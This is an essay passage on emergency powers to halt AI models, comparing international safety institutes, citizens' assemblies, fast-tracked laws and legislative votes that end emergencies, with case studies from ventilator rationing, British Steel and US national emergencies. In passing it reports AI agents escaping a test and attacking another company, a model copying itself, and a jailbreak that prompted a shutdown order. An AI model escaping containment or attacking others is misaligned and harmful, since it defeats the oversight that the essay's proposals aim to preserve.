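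Safety institutes could reduce that danger by requiring evidence, but they are government bodies, and the American one belongs to the department that took Fable 5 offline. The most thorough tests also require secret information, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Chinese officials would then have to rely on an American institute's judgment of an American model. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five organizations that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes recognize one another's results and that an international body carry out inspections, but they do not explain what would happen if two institutes disagreed.

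A more basic objection is that science cannot determine which risks are acceptable. An expert may estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but whether its medical benefits justify that chance is a question for the people who would live with both. Elected representatives could set a risk limit in the treaty and leave experts to estimate whether a model exceeds it. Nuclear regulators can do something like this because engineers have decades of experience with reactors and can calculate how one is likely to fail. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a frontier model, so an institute applying a numerical limit would still rely heavily on its own judgment.

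A treaty could limit how long that judgment has effect. An institute's finding would start a pause of perhaps 30 days, and member states could vote to end it sooner. Extending it would need a fresh finding and a majority vote, with no veto. This is weaker than snapback, under which sanctions last until the Council agrees to lift them, a decision any permanent member can veto. But it would keep a rival from using one disputed finding to hold a model back for years.

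## Public deliberation held before an emergency

Long before an emergency, ordinary people can work out which risks they would accept. Organizers bring a group together, explain the facts, and let them debate a choice that officials might later have to make within hours. Between 2012 and 2014, American researchers had people across Maryland discuss who should get a ventilator if there were too few during a pandemic.

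### Rationing ventilators in Maryland

*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 half-day forums that a team led by Johns Hopkins researchers held with 324 people. Eight forums were for the general public and seven were for health and disaster workers. The team separated the two groups so that nobody's apparent expertise would sway the discussion. It recruited through newspaper and radio advertisements, flyers, Craigslist and community groups, and gave lay participants lunch and a gift card. It could not afford random sampling, and the lay participants did not closely resemble the state's population, with Democrats outnumbering Republicans by more than five to one.

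Participants received a background document in advance. At tables of five to nine people, with a trained facilitator, they discussed who should get a ventilator and whether doctors should ever take one from a patient who needs it to save another. Each table then put questions to a panel of experts, whom the organizers had told to stick to facts. Participants filled in surveys before and after the discussion. Their answers afterwards on six possible principles were as follows:

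| Who should get priority? | Use this often or always | Use this first |
|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the illness | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| Those likely to live longest after recovering | 56.3% | 37.6% |
| Those of most value to others in a pandemic | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 29.5% | 3.2% |
| Whoever comes first | 21.1% | 9.5% |
| Winners of a lottery | 4.2% | 1.4% |

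Most participants did not want to rely on a single principle. Views also differed by race, which the totals don't show. Black participants had about a third of white participants' odds of favoring the patients likely to live longest, and were more inclined to favor first come, first served.

Taking a ventilator away troubled people most. After the discussion, 63 percent thought doctors should sometimes do it, 22 percent disagreed and the rest were unsure. About half of the people whose earlier and later answers the team could compare, 122 of them, changed their minds that day. Biddison and colleagues did not report in which direction. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021) describes participants who came to see that reallocating ventilators would probably save more lives.

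### A plan the state never adopted

After funding delays, the Hopkins team finished its rationing framework in August 2017. The drafters adopted the forums' main principle, saving the most lives, but left out the third most popular, "value to others." That principle had proved hard to reconcile with the work of bioethicists, who generally oppose giving front-line workers priority. The drafters also gave little weight to how long a patient might live after recovering, because community members feared this would penalize people whose lives racism and poor care had already shortened.

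The state took no action on the framework. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, four large hospital systems began turning it into a working plan, and a fifth joined later. Together they ran more than half of the state's hospitals, according to an abstract published by Johns Hopkins Medicine. Maryland's governor could have ordered every hospital to follow the plan if rationing became necessary. The order would also have protected doctors from lawsuits and prosecution for actions such as removing a ventilator without consent. Doctors would have had this protection before they acted, whereas an act of indemnity grants it afterward.

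The governor put the plan on hold until it was needed. The hospital systems asked people who saw drafts not to share them, and several hospitals never received one. At a small hospital on the Eastern Shore, the director of chaplaincy had to search for advice on what to do if resources ran out. Maryland added beds and got through the spring without rationing, so nobody found out whether patients' families would have accepted the plan. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network (MHECN, 2022) recommended an agreed framework to hospitals across the state.

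Forum participants had asked for clear rules that everyone would know in advance. In 2020 they got an unpublished plan with no official standing. The forums did shape that plan, and without them the hospital systems would have had less to start from. But the forums had no power to authorize doctors to act, and the one official with that power did not use it.

### What officials did with advice on flu vaccine

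The Public Engagement Pilot Project on Pandemic Influenza, held in 2005, had a closer connection to government. The US health department was revising its plan for pandemic influenza and had not settled who should be vaccinated first while vaccine was scarce. According to the project's report, *Citizen Voices on Pandemic Flu Choices* (2005), about 300 people took part. Some 50 representatives of interested organizations and consultants met twice in Washington, and more than 100 citizens spent a day on the question in Atlanta. About 150 others in Massachusetts, Nebraska and Oregon then commented on the results.

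The citizens and the organizations agreed that the first goal should be to keep society functioning, and the second to reduce deaths and hospital stays. They wanted officials to use as few doses as possible on the first goal, leaving the rest for people at the highest risk. Two federal expert committees, working separately, gave more weight to people at high risk and less to most of the workers who keep society running.

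The department's plan, published in early November, described how it had considered the project's priorities and called for more public discussion of this kind. The department gave the advice a respectful hearing, but the plan does not show that the advice changed anything. Two years later, a federal working group ranked key health and safety personnel and children highest in a new draft, and officials held more public meetings on it, as CIDRAP's *Public weighs in on pandemic vaccine allocation plan* reported. The emphasis on essential workers resembles what the citizens had wanted, but the working group may have reached it independently.

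The participants ranked the goals themselves and asked health experts to choose the specific groups of people. They did not want politicians without public health qualifications to make that choice.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies are designed to avoid the self-selection that affected the Maryland forums. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual method. Organizers invite a random sample of the population, then draw lots among those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, gender and income. Members hear from experts, discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator, then vote on recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide but acknowledges that they are slow and expensive.

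Participants in a deliberative poll answer a questionnaire, study balanced briefing materials, question experts, talk in small groups, and then answer the questionnaire again. They do not have to agree on a text. The organizers can compare the participants' answers with those of a control group that did not deliberate, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of the week's news.

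Both methods still depend on who agrees to come. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend for four days, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a university education and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted draw for the 40 seats partly corrected these imbalances, but it could not include people who had not responded to the letter.

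### What the public has deliberated about in AI

The Swiss participants had four days to cover all of AI policy and chose their own issues. They approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime. No proposal dealt with halting an AI system or with emergency powers, although participants were uneasy about losing control. In the survey beforehand, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the assembly called in its preamble for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own.

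That same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents. They favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, though they became more open to these if, for example, the user had to approve an action before the agent finalized it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies as collaborators. The lab had run another poll in October, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law does not regulate generative AI.

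Two assemblies in 2026 considered governments' own use of AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, organizers invited 5,000 people, 376 applied and 78 met on eight days between April and June. Their best-known idea is a care chatbot, which Mehr Demokratie reported in *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*.

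None of these five exercises appears to have covered when a state may halt an AI system or who should decide. Governments and companies tend to commission deliberation on decisions they already face, and before June 2026 few people saw a sudden shutdown as one of them.

Opinion polls have come closer to the subject, but they don't measure what people think after deliberating. In February 2026 a survey asked 1,004 likely US voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements about AI, and large majorities rejected fast, lightly regulated development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, presented the results in *New Poll* (2026). The answers are good evidence of the voters' mood, but respondents to such a poll, like those in the poll on pausing AI development that Klaassen and Frazier cite, do not have to consider how long a halt should last or what to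 do about a hospital that relies on the model. Maryland's participants had to consider questions of that kind, and half of them changed their minds about the hardest one.

### What an assembly on AI emergencies could decide

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that assemblies set the bounds of emergency action beforehand and review afterwards whether officials stayed within them. Officials would act alone during the emergency, because an assembly is too slow and lacks the specialized knowledge to diagnose a technical incident, and it might have to see information that is dangerous to spread.

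The most useful question to put to an assembly would be how much evidence should justify a halt. For example, if a model used by millions of people had a 2 percent chance of enabling a serious attack on hospitals, would members suspend it for two weeks? Would they still do so after ten such suspensions had turned out to be unnecessary? Their answers would give a drafter a more specific standard than "necessary and appropriate," the wording in the EU's AI Act.

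Members could also decide how long a halt may last without a new decision. The FRONTIER Act would allow 45 days for a provisional order, and Lieu's draft sets no limit. An assembly might choose a different limit, and could explain why, after hearing from a small business built on a suspended model and a hospital that had been through a cyberattack. It could also decide who must be told, and how soon. Lutnick gave Anthropic no reasons for the order in June, and the public heard the case for it from a former official.

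An assembly could not have determined whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was trivial or dangerous. That required testing the model, comparing it with its rivals, and probably reading classified assessments. The ventilator framework left this kind of technical judgment to doctors. Participants said that survival should count most, and doctors would have estimated each patient's chances with a score based on organ function.

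The division is not entirely clean, though, because a technical measure can include a judgment about whom to put at risk. Elson and colleagues note that the score could understate the prospects of some people with chronic conditions, such as cerebral palsy, if doctors did not allow for their normal state of health. An AI testing institute would make similar judgments whenever it chose which error to tolerate, so an assembly should at least tell it which error is worse. The assembly could also choose the institute rather than a minister to judge whether a model meets the trigger, much as the 2005 participants preferred health experts to politicians.

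### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a small selected group has no authority to decide for everyone else. Defenders of assemblies say that a random sample resembles the public, but Lafont replies that it does so only at the start. Members then study and argue, as they are meant to, and many change their minds. By the end they hold views that their fellow citizens may not share, and those citizens must defer to people they did not choose and cannot vote out.

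The evidence from these exercises supports the premise that deliberation can move participants' views away from those of the wider public. More effective deliberation can widen that gap. In Maryland, half of the participants changed their minds within a day about reallocating ventilators, while their neighbors had heard none of the discussion. The Swiss participants finished with a more favorable view of AI, on average, than they had at the start.

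One reply is that assemblies only advise. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* points out that the Snohomish County council decides whether to carry out the assembly's recommendations. This reply meets Lafont's objection by giving up the claim to authority. But an advisory role also lets officials shelve the advice, as Maryland did, or present the parts they like as the will of the people.

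A referendum returns the decision to the whole electorate, who can hear an assembly's reasons and still vote no. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums, according to an essay in Fortune (2023). But most Irish voters already had convictions about abortion, while few people anywhere have convictions about the standard of evidence for suspending an AI model. A referendum on emergency powers might attract little attention or become a vote on the current government.

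The third reply, adoption by a legislature, fits emergency powers best. A minister needs a law to halt a model anyway, and voters can remove the legislators who pass it. Parliament could write an assembly's answers on evidence, duration and notice into a triggered power, or explain publicly why it had departed from them. The assembly would then show legislators what citizens think after considering the choice, which a poll cannot do.

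The political theorist Hélène Landemore is more willing to act on imperfect consent. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a quick worldwide consultation through AI chatbots. Online deliberation among real people would follow, and then citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, that could amend or replace the earlier results. She concedes that the unrepresentative first stage would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected this. That is true, but the later correction does not show that the excluded women were obliged to accept the original rules. A consultation on emergency shutdowns would also have a practical problem, because it would run on the platforms of companies whose models a government might want to shut down.

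### When considered views go out of date

Six years passed between the last Maryland forum and the first COVID-19 patients. In that time nobody updated the framework for a new disease, and doctors lacked data on whether its survival score would work for COVID-19. Civil rights advocates also raised objections, such as to using age to break ties, that had not shaped the 2017 text. Biddison and colleagues had hoped the forums would become an ongoing way to adapt the rules as technology and priorities changed.

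AI changes faster than ventilators do, so the results of public deliberation about it may go out of date sooner. In November 2025 the Stanford participants were open to giving agents riskier tasks if there were safeguards for privacy or user control. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. After that news, the participants may well still prefer approval and control, but they might have changed their minds about which tasks are low-risk.

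Judgments about values probably last longer than judgments about particular systems. If an assembly answered "How many needless halts would you accept to prevent one attack on hospitals?", its guidance would still make sense for models not yet built. An assembly that approved a list of dangerous models or a limit on computing power would need to meet again within months. But value judgments also depend on the case. The 2005 participants put essential workers ahead of the sick and elderly for vaccine, while only 17 percent of the Maryland participants put a patient's value to others first when allocating ventilators. Both groups could be right, because a nurse can keep working after a vaccination but not while on a ventilator.

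A permanent assembly would reduce the problem, because new members could revisit the rules each year. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a June 2026 recommendation that the British government establish one on AI and society. A permanent body costs more, though, and might develop its own habits and favorites. A cheaper arrangement would give the advice an expiry date. If Parliament based a shutdown power on an assembly's answers, the power could lapse after two years unless a new assembly had reconsidered them and Parliament had voted again. Any use of the power should bring the review forward, because members would then have a real case to judge.

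## Laws passed in days instead of powers granted beforehand

Shutdown bills, treaties and citizens' assemblies all assume that officials need some authority or guidance in place before an emergency. A legislature that can pass a law in a day might make this preparation unnecessary. A minister who learned on Sunday that a model was dangerous could ask parliament for a power on Monday, and members would vote with the actual case in front of them. Legislators in the United States and Britain have done this for emergencies outside AI, with mixed results:

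| Law | Proposal to law | Final votes | Changes on the way | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US authorization of military force, 2001 | 6 days | Senate 98–0, House 420–1 | Congress narrowed the president's draft | Presidents relied on it for over two decades |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | 13 days | Senate 74–25, House 263–171 | It grew from 3 pages to 451 | New purchases ended in 2010 |
| British data retention act, 2014 | 7 days | Commons 449–33 | MPs added regular reports and a review | Courts ruled against it, and it expired in 2016 |
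| British steel act, 2025 | 1 day | No recorded vote | None | Parliament passed a fuller law in 2026 |

### One Saturday in April

In March 2025 the Chinese company Jingye, which owned British Steel, said it might close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain. Blast furnaces run continuously, and one that cools for lack of raw materials may never work again. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), the government offered Jingye £500 million on March 24 to help convert the plant. Talks failed, and on April 11 ministers had Parliament recalled from its Easter break to sit the next day, a Saturday.

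Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds published the bill about 90 minutes before the House of Commons met at 11 a.m. MPs first approved a timetable that ended every stage at 2 p.m. (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Parliamentary debates in the Commons on 12th Apr 2025*, 2025). The opening debate used up all of that time. Members had tabled eight amendments, three of them to add a sunset clause, but the deputy speaker, Caroline Nokes, told them that by long-standing practice she could not call a vote on an amendment that nobody had debated (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The bill became law at 6 p.m.

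The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the minister direct any steelmaker in England whose equipment is at risk of going out of use, if the minister thinks keeping it in use is in the public interest. If the company disobeys or seems likely to, the minister may do "anything" with the equipment that the company could do. Disobeying a direction can mean two years in prison. Reynolds told MPs he did not want these powers "a minute longer than is necessary," but the Act has no end date and Parliament gets no vote on the directions.

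The need for speed made the law broader. Reynolds explained that a bill naming British Steel would have been a "hybrid" bill, which affects particular private interests and so follows a slower procedure that lets those affected object. To avoid the delay, he took power over the whole industry.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make emergency regulations, and Reynolds said his bill "broadly replicates" what they could have done under it. He thought it was better to ask Parliament for its consent than to try to meet that Act's threshold. One advantage was that Parliament knew exactly which plant was in trouble. But regulations under the 2004 Act lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Parliament had set those limits when it had time to think, and it gave them up by passing a new law in a day.

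The next steel law took two months. Ministers introduced a nationalization bill in May 2026, it became law on July 15, and the government took ownership of British Steel the next day, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026). This time Parliament secured a sunset clause, which ministers can extend only two years at a time, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). Some of the extra care may be because ownership is a bigger step than control, but MPs also wanted a sunset clause in 2025 and ran out of time to vote on one.

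### How a legislature speeds up

A recall brings legislators back during a recess. In Britain, ministers ask the Speaker of the Commons, who decides whether the public interest requires it. The US president can convene Congress on "extraordinary occasions," and congressional leaders can usually call members back from a recess.

Next, the legislature has to shorten its procedure. A British bill normally passes through several stages in each House, with days or weeks between them. The government can use its majority in the Commons to hold all the Commons stages in one sitting, and the House of Lords can suspend its rule against taking two stages on the same day. The US House can "suspend the rules," which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate can move just as quickly if no senator objects, but a minority can delay most bills unless 60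 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

A guaranteed vote gets around that kind of obstruction. Congress passes a law in advance that sets a deadline for committees, limits debate and bars amendments, so that members must eventually vote yes or no. This does not ensure that they are well informed. Congress has used this method for trade agreements since 1974, and the 2008 bank rescue included a version of it. The Treasury received its $700 billion in installments, and Congress had 15 days to try to block the last $350 billion. In January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking it. Congress also has an expedited vote for ending a national emergency.

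### Two American votes, and what came after them

In September 2008, with large banks failing, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy their bad assets. It would have barred every court from reviewing his decisions. Negotiators spent a week on the text, but the House rejected it on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, as McEowen recounts in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*. The Dow Jones index fell by 778 points that day, its largest point drop until then. The Senate passed its own version two days later, and the House accepted it on October 3, with 58 members newly voting yes.

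The final bailout law allowed some court review, created several oversight bodies and put an end date on the program, but negotiators had agreed on most of these protections before the House voted no. After the defeat, leaders mainly added higher insurance for bank deposits and a large package of tax breaks, which the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning* calls "sweeteners." The defeat therefore only partly supports the common claim that a hurried legislature can still say no and get a better bill. The chance of losing probably improved the bill more than the loss itself did, because it gave members something to bargain with from the start.

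The law still let Paulson buy "any assets from any firms at any price," in the words of the Lawrence Journal-World's *Congress clears hotly contested bailout bill*. Paulson soon put money directly into banks by buying their shares, though he had presented the plan to Congress differently. Later that year the government lent some of the bailout money to carmakers.

Congress had moved faster still seven years earlier, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The next day, the White House proposed a resolution that would have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Congress refused to go that far and authorized force only against the nations, organizations or people that the president determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or had harbored those responsible. Both chambers passed the resolution on September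 14. Representative Barbara Lee, the only member to vote no, warned of a war with "neither an exit strategy nor a focused target." President George W. Bush signed it on September 18.

The authorization was a response to one event, but it became a standing delegation of power. Congress gave it no end date and named no country or group. Successive presidents interpreted it to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in it, and used it against al-Shabaab, a group in Somalia that formed years after the attacks. From 2014 they also used it against the Islamic State, which had by then broken with al-Qaeda.

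Congress cut back the president's request in both cases, but it required much more of the Treasury afterwards. The Treasury had a fixed sum, an expiry date and a second vote to get through within months. The 2001 text never required a president to return to Congress, and members who disliked a new use of it would have had to pass a law, probably over a veto, to stop it. An emergency AI law drafted like the 2001 text could be passed in response to one rogue model and still be the basis for shutdowns 20 years later.

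### A week to legislate, after three months of waiting

British phone and internet companies kept records of who contacted whom, and when, under rules based on a European Union directive. The EU's top court struck down the directive on April 8, 2014. The British government waited until July 10 to publish a replacement bill, which it called urgent, and the bill became law on July 17. Police needed the records, and companies might have started deleting them, but that had been true since April.

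Two MPs from opposing parties, David Davis and Tom Watson, took the government to court. Exactly one year after the law passed, the High Court ruled that its central section breached EU law. The EU court reached a similar conclusion in December 2016, ten days before the act was due to expire. By then Parliament had passed a replacement after a much longer process.

The sunset clause probably did as much good as the lawsuit, because record-keeping continued while the courts deliberated. The lawsuit worked only because EU law then outranked British statutes. Today, British judges could review a minister's order under an emergency AI law but could not strike down the law itself, so mistakes Parliament made in haste would be harder to correct. American courts can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution, but not for poor drafting alone.

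### The Lords' checklist

Five years before the data law, the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) proposed standards for hurried bills. The committee wanted a minister to explain to the House why a bill needed to be fast-tracked and why each part of it had to be rushed, and to repeat the explanation in the notes published with the bill. It also wanted a sunset clause "whenever possible" and an automatic review after the bill became law. The government adopted the recommendations on explaining and justifying speed, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010).

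The committee also listed the bills that Parliament had rushed since 1974. Ministers wanted some of them to fix errors in earlier laws, not to respond to a crisis. Rushed legislation produces such errors, and apparently ordinary legislation does too. A 1982 measure on Scottish property valuation, for example, undid the unintended effect of a repeal.

Governments have followed the checklist unevenly. The 2014 act had a sunset clause and a review, but the three-month delay left little time to scrutinize it. Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets ‘constitutionally unacceptable’ fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation* reported that in 2019 the committee called the routine fast-tracking of laws for Northern Ireland "constitutionally unacceptable." Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained that the notes to the steel bill stated there was no sunset clause and no planned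 review but gave no reason for either (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Laing of Elderslie contributions to the Steel Industry* (2025)).

The minister in the Lords, Baroness Jones, then argued that a fixed end date would create uncertainty for thousands of workers and that, if the problem dragged on, ministers "might have to come back to Parliament." Uncertainty is a fair concern for a steelworks that needs long-term investment, but the purpose of a sunset is to make ministers come back to Parliament. Jones did promise an update every four sitting weeks and a debate within six months, and Lord Hunt, a Conservative, withdrew his sunset amendment in return (Parallel Parliament, *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate*, 2025). The legal researcher Tasneem Ghazi objects in *Anything but Ironclad* that these promises depended on the government's good faith, since nothing in the Act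 enforced them.

### What a quick vote is worth

Representatives who pass a law during an emergency know what they are consenting to, which is a great advantage over granting a power years earlier. Nobody has to ask whether a vote in 2018 on "emerging technologies" covered a chatbot in 2026. Representatives know which company is involved, the official has to defend the request in public, and voters know which members supported it.

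But the members may know very little else. Meg Hillier, a Labour MP who supported the steel bill, had had ten minutes to read it. When she asked what it might cost taxpayers, Reynolds talked about compensation for Jingye and gave no estimate. The National Audit Office found that by the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million keeping the plant going. The official assessment of the law's impact came out that month, nine months after the vote, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025). Members would know even less when voting on an AI model. MPs knew what a blast furnace was and that it was going cold, whereas a vote on the Fable 5 jailbreak would have depended on a secret evaluation that the company disputed.

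Frightened legislators find it as hard to vote against a rushed bill as to refuse ratification after the government has acted, and a government can exploit this by waiting. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, supported the steel bill but pointed out that the circumstances behind it "have been known for some time" (Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Take Note* (2025)). If ministers delay until only hours remain, legislators have to choose between the government's text and a disaster, and the ministers responsible for the delay get the powers they wanted.

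A legislature may be unable to meet when an emergency law is needed. Britain has no MPs for about five weeks before a general election. A cyberattack that stopped flights and phone networks could keep members of Congress from reaching Washington.

### Which AI measures could wait

Some drastic measures can wait three to fourteen days. If a developer has secured a suspended model's weights, a government loses little by letting legislators debate whether to destroy them. Closing a data center can usually wait too, once its operator has cut off the dangerous system, and so can halting a training run that has weeks left, as long as the unfinished model cannot act outside the developer's machines.

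The June order against Anthropic is a closer case. Officials might reasonably have wanted the models offline on the first night. But the controls lasted longer than Congress took to pass the bank rescue, so members could have voted on whether to continue them.

Legislation would be too slow to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights that evening, or to contain a model that is copying itself. It would also have failed in the July attack on Hugging Face, because for the first four days even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would not have known whom to restrain.

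The claim that no advance power is needed is therefore wrong for the first few days but quite strong after that. A narrow triggered power could cover a short suspension, and the legislature could vote on anything longer. Congress took thirteen days in 2008, which would just fit within the fourteen-day halt in the hypothetical law described at the start.

### Bills kept in a drawer

Governments can save more time by drafting a bill before they need it. British officials spent years between the world wars preparing emergency legislation, and Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day in August 1939. The Coronavirus Act 2020 grew out of a draft written for pandemic flu. American presidents keep secret "presidential emergency action documents," which include draft orders and messages to Congress for use in a catastrophe.

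Keeping a draft emergency bill secret loses much of the benefit of preparing it. If a government published the draft, legislators and companies could look for mistakes before an emergency, such as the wrong cross-reference in Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown clause. The draft would give officials no power until the legislature passed it, and legislators could still change it to fit the emergency. The risk is that officials fill the bill with powers they already wanted. Much of the USA Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, drew on surveillance proposals that officials had wanted for years. Publishing the draft early would at least let opponents argue against such powers before an emergency.

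AI proposals have mostly focused on other kinds of preparation. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote a model law in 2024 that provided for rapid intervention in an AI emergency, but it wanted Congress to enact the law immediately. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," according to Zvi's *RTFB*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes Chinese President Xi Jinping calling in April 2025 for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response." Such systems would help a government notice an emergency but would not settle what law it would use.

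If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, the bill could serve as a reserve draft, since it already contains definitions and provisions for hearings and time limits. A committee could revise the text each year and rehearse passing it, leaving blanks for the name of the system and the evidence against it. The committee should fill in the end date in advance, because two of the four laws in the table passed without one.

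## Ending emergency powers by a vote of the legislature

A legislature that lets an official act first can keep the power to stop the measure by a vote. How well this control, called legislative termination, works depends on the rules governing the vote. South Korea's parliament ended a president's martial law in 2024 with a single overnight vote. The US Congress voted twice in 2019 to end an emergency, but it lasted until a new president took office.

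### How Congress lost its simple vote

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the bank failures of 1933, and that about 470 special powers were available to presidents in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president can still declare an emergency alone, which makes powers in other statutes available. But the president must now specify which powers to use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also let Congress end an emergency sooner by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass by simple majority and the president does not sign.

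In 1983, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to overrule executive decisions without sending a bill to the president, in an immigration case called *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa but persuaded the immigration service to let him stay in the United States. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House overruled this one without debate or a recorded vote. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the House's action was legislation, which must pass both chambers and then go to the president, as Project On Government Oversight's *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha* explains. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that Congress would have to either write hopelessly detailed laws or give up control of the powers it delegated.

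Chadha's case was sympathetic, since one chamber of Congress had ordered him out of the country without giving reasons, but White's warning also proved fair. In 1985 Congress amended the 1976 Act to fit the ruling, and an emergency now ends early only if the president ends it or if, in the U.S. Code's words, "there is enacted into law a joint resolution" terminating it. The president can veto that resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override the veto and take back a power it can grant by simple majority. If every member votes, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 senators, or 146 of the 435 representatives.

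The Act does make it hard for congressional leaders to keep a resolution to end an emergency from reaching a vote. Once a member introduces one, a committee has fifteen calendar days to report it, and the chamber must vote within three more (U.S. Congress, *National Emergencies Act*, 2023). Each chamber is also supposed to "meet to consider a vote" on every emergency at least once every six months. Congress has mostly ignored this duty, and doing so has no legal effect. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that an emergency over Nicaragua continued even though Congress had not held its review. For more than 45 years, presidents renewed an emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

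Congress can end an emergency when the president goes along with it. In 2023 it passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, and President Joe Biden signed it. A House member later said in the Congressional Record that Biden had opposed the resolution at first but gave way to strong support from both parties. Biden had already announced that the emergency would end in May, so the resolution brought the date forward by about a month.

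### Six votes on a border wall

In early 2019 President Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion for barriers. He signed that budget on February 15 and declared a national emergency the same day, which allowed him to move up to $3.6 billion from military construction projects to the wall. Before Congress had voted on the emergency, Above the Law (2019) predicted that Trump would veto any resolution to end it and that there might not be enough Republicans to override him. Congress went through the whole cycle twice:

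| Date in 2019 | Chamber and question | Yes–No | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | House, end the emergency | 245–182 | Passed |
| March 14 | Senate, end the emergency | 59–41 | Passed, then vetoed |
| March 26 | House, override the veto | 248–181 | 38 votes short |
| September 25 | Senate, end the emergency | 54–41 | Passed |
| September 27 | House, end the emergency | 236–174 | Passed, then vetoed |
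| October 17 | Senate, override the veto | 53–36 | 7 votes short |

Under the Act as Congress wrote it in 1976, the emergency would have ended on March 14. Instead it lasted another 22 months, until Biden ended it on his first day in office.

Making termination hard has some merit. Otherwise, a bare majority might cancel an emergency measure after a week of bad press, and a company that the government has halted would lobby for that. But the border emergency was a poor case for this protection. Congress had already considered the question at length and decided how much money to give, and the president used the emergency to get around that decision.

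### The year the calendar stopped

Trump declared another emergency on February 1, 2025, over illegal drugs and migrants arriving from Canada, with parallel declarations for Mexico and China. In April he declared one over the trade deficit. In each case he imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that presidents mostly use for sanctions.

House Democrats could have forced a vote within 18 days under the 1976 Act. Republican leaders prevented this with a sentence in a procedural resolution that the House adopted in March 2025, which said that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of the Act, according to National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explained that a committee can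 let a resolution die if the fifteen days never pass. The House used the same device in April to protect the emergency over the trade deficit, and in September it extended that protection until January 31, 2026, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

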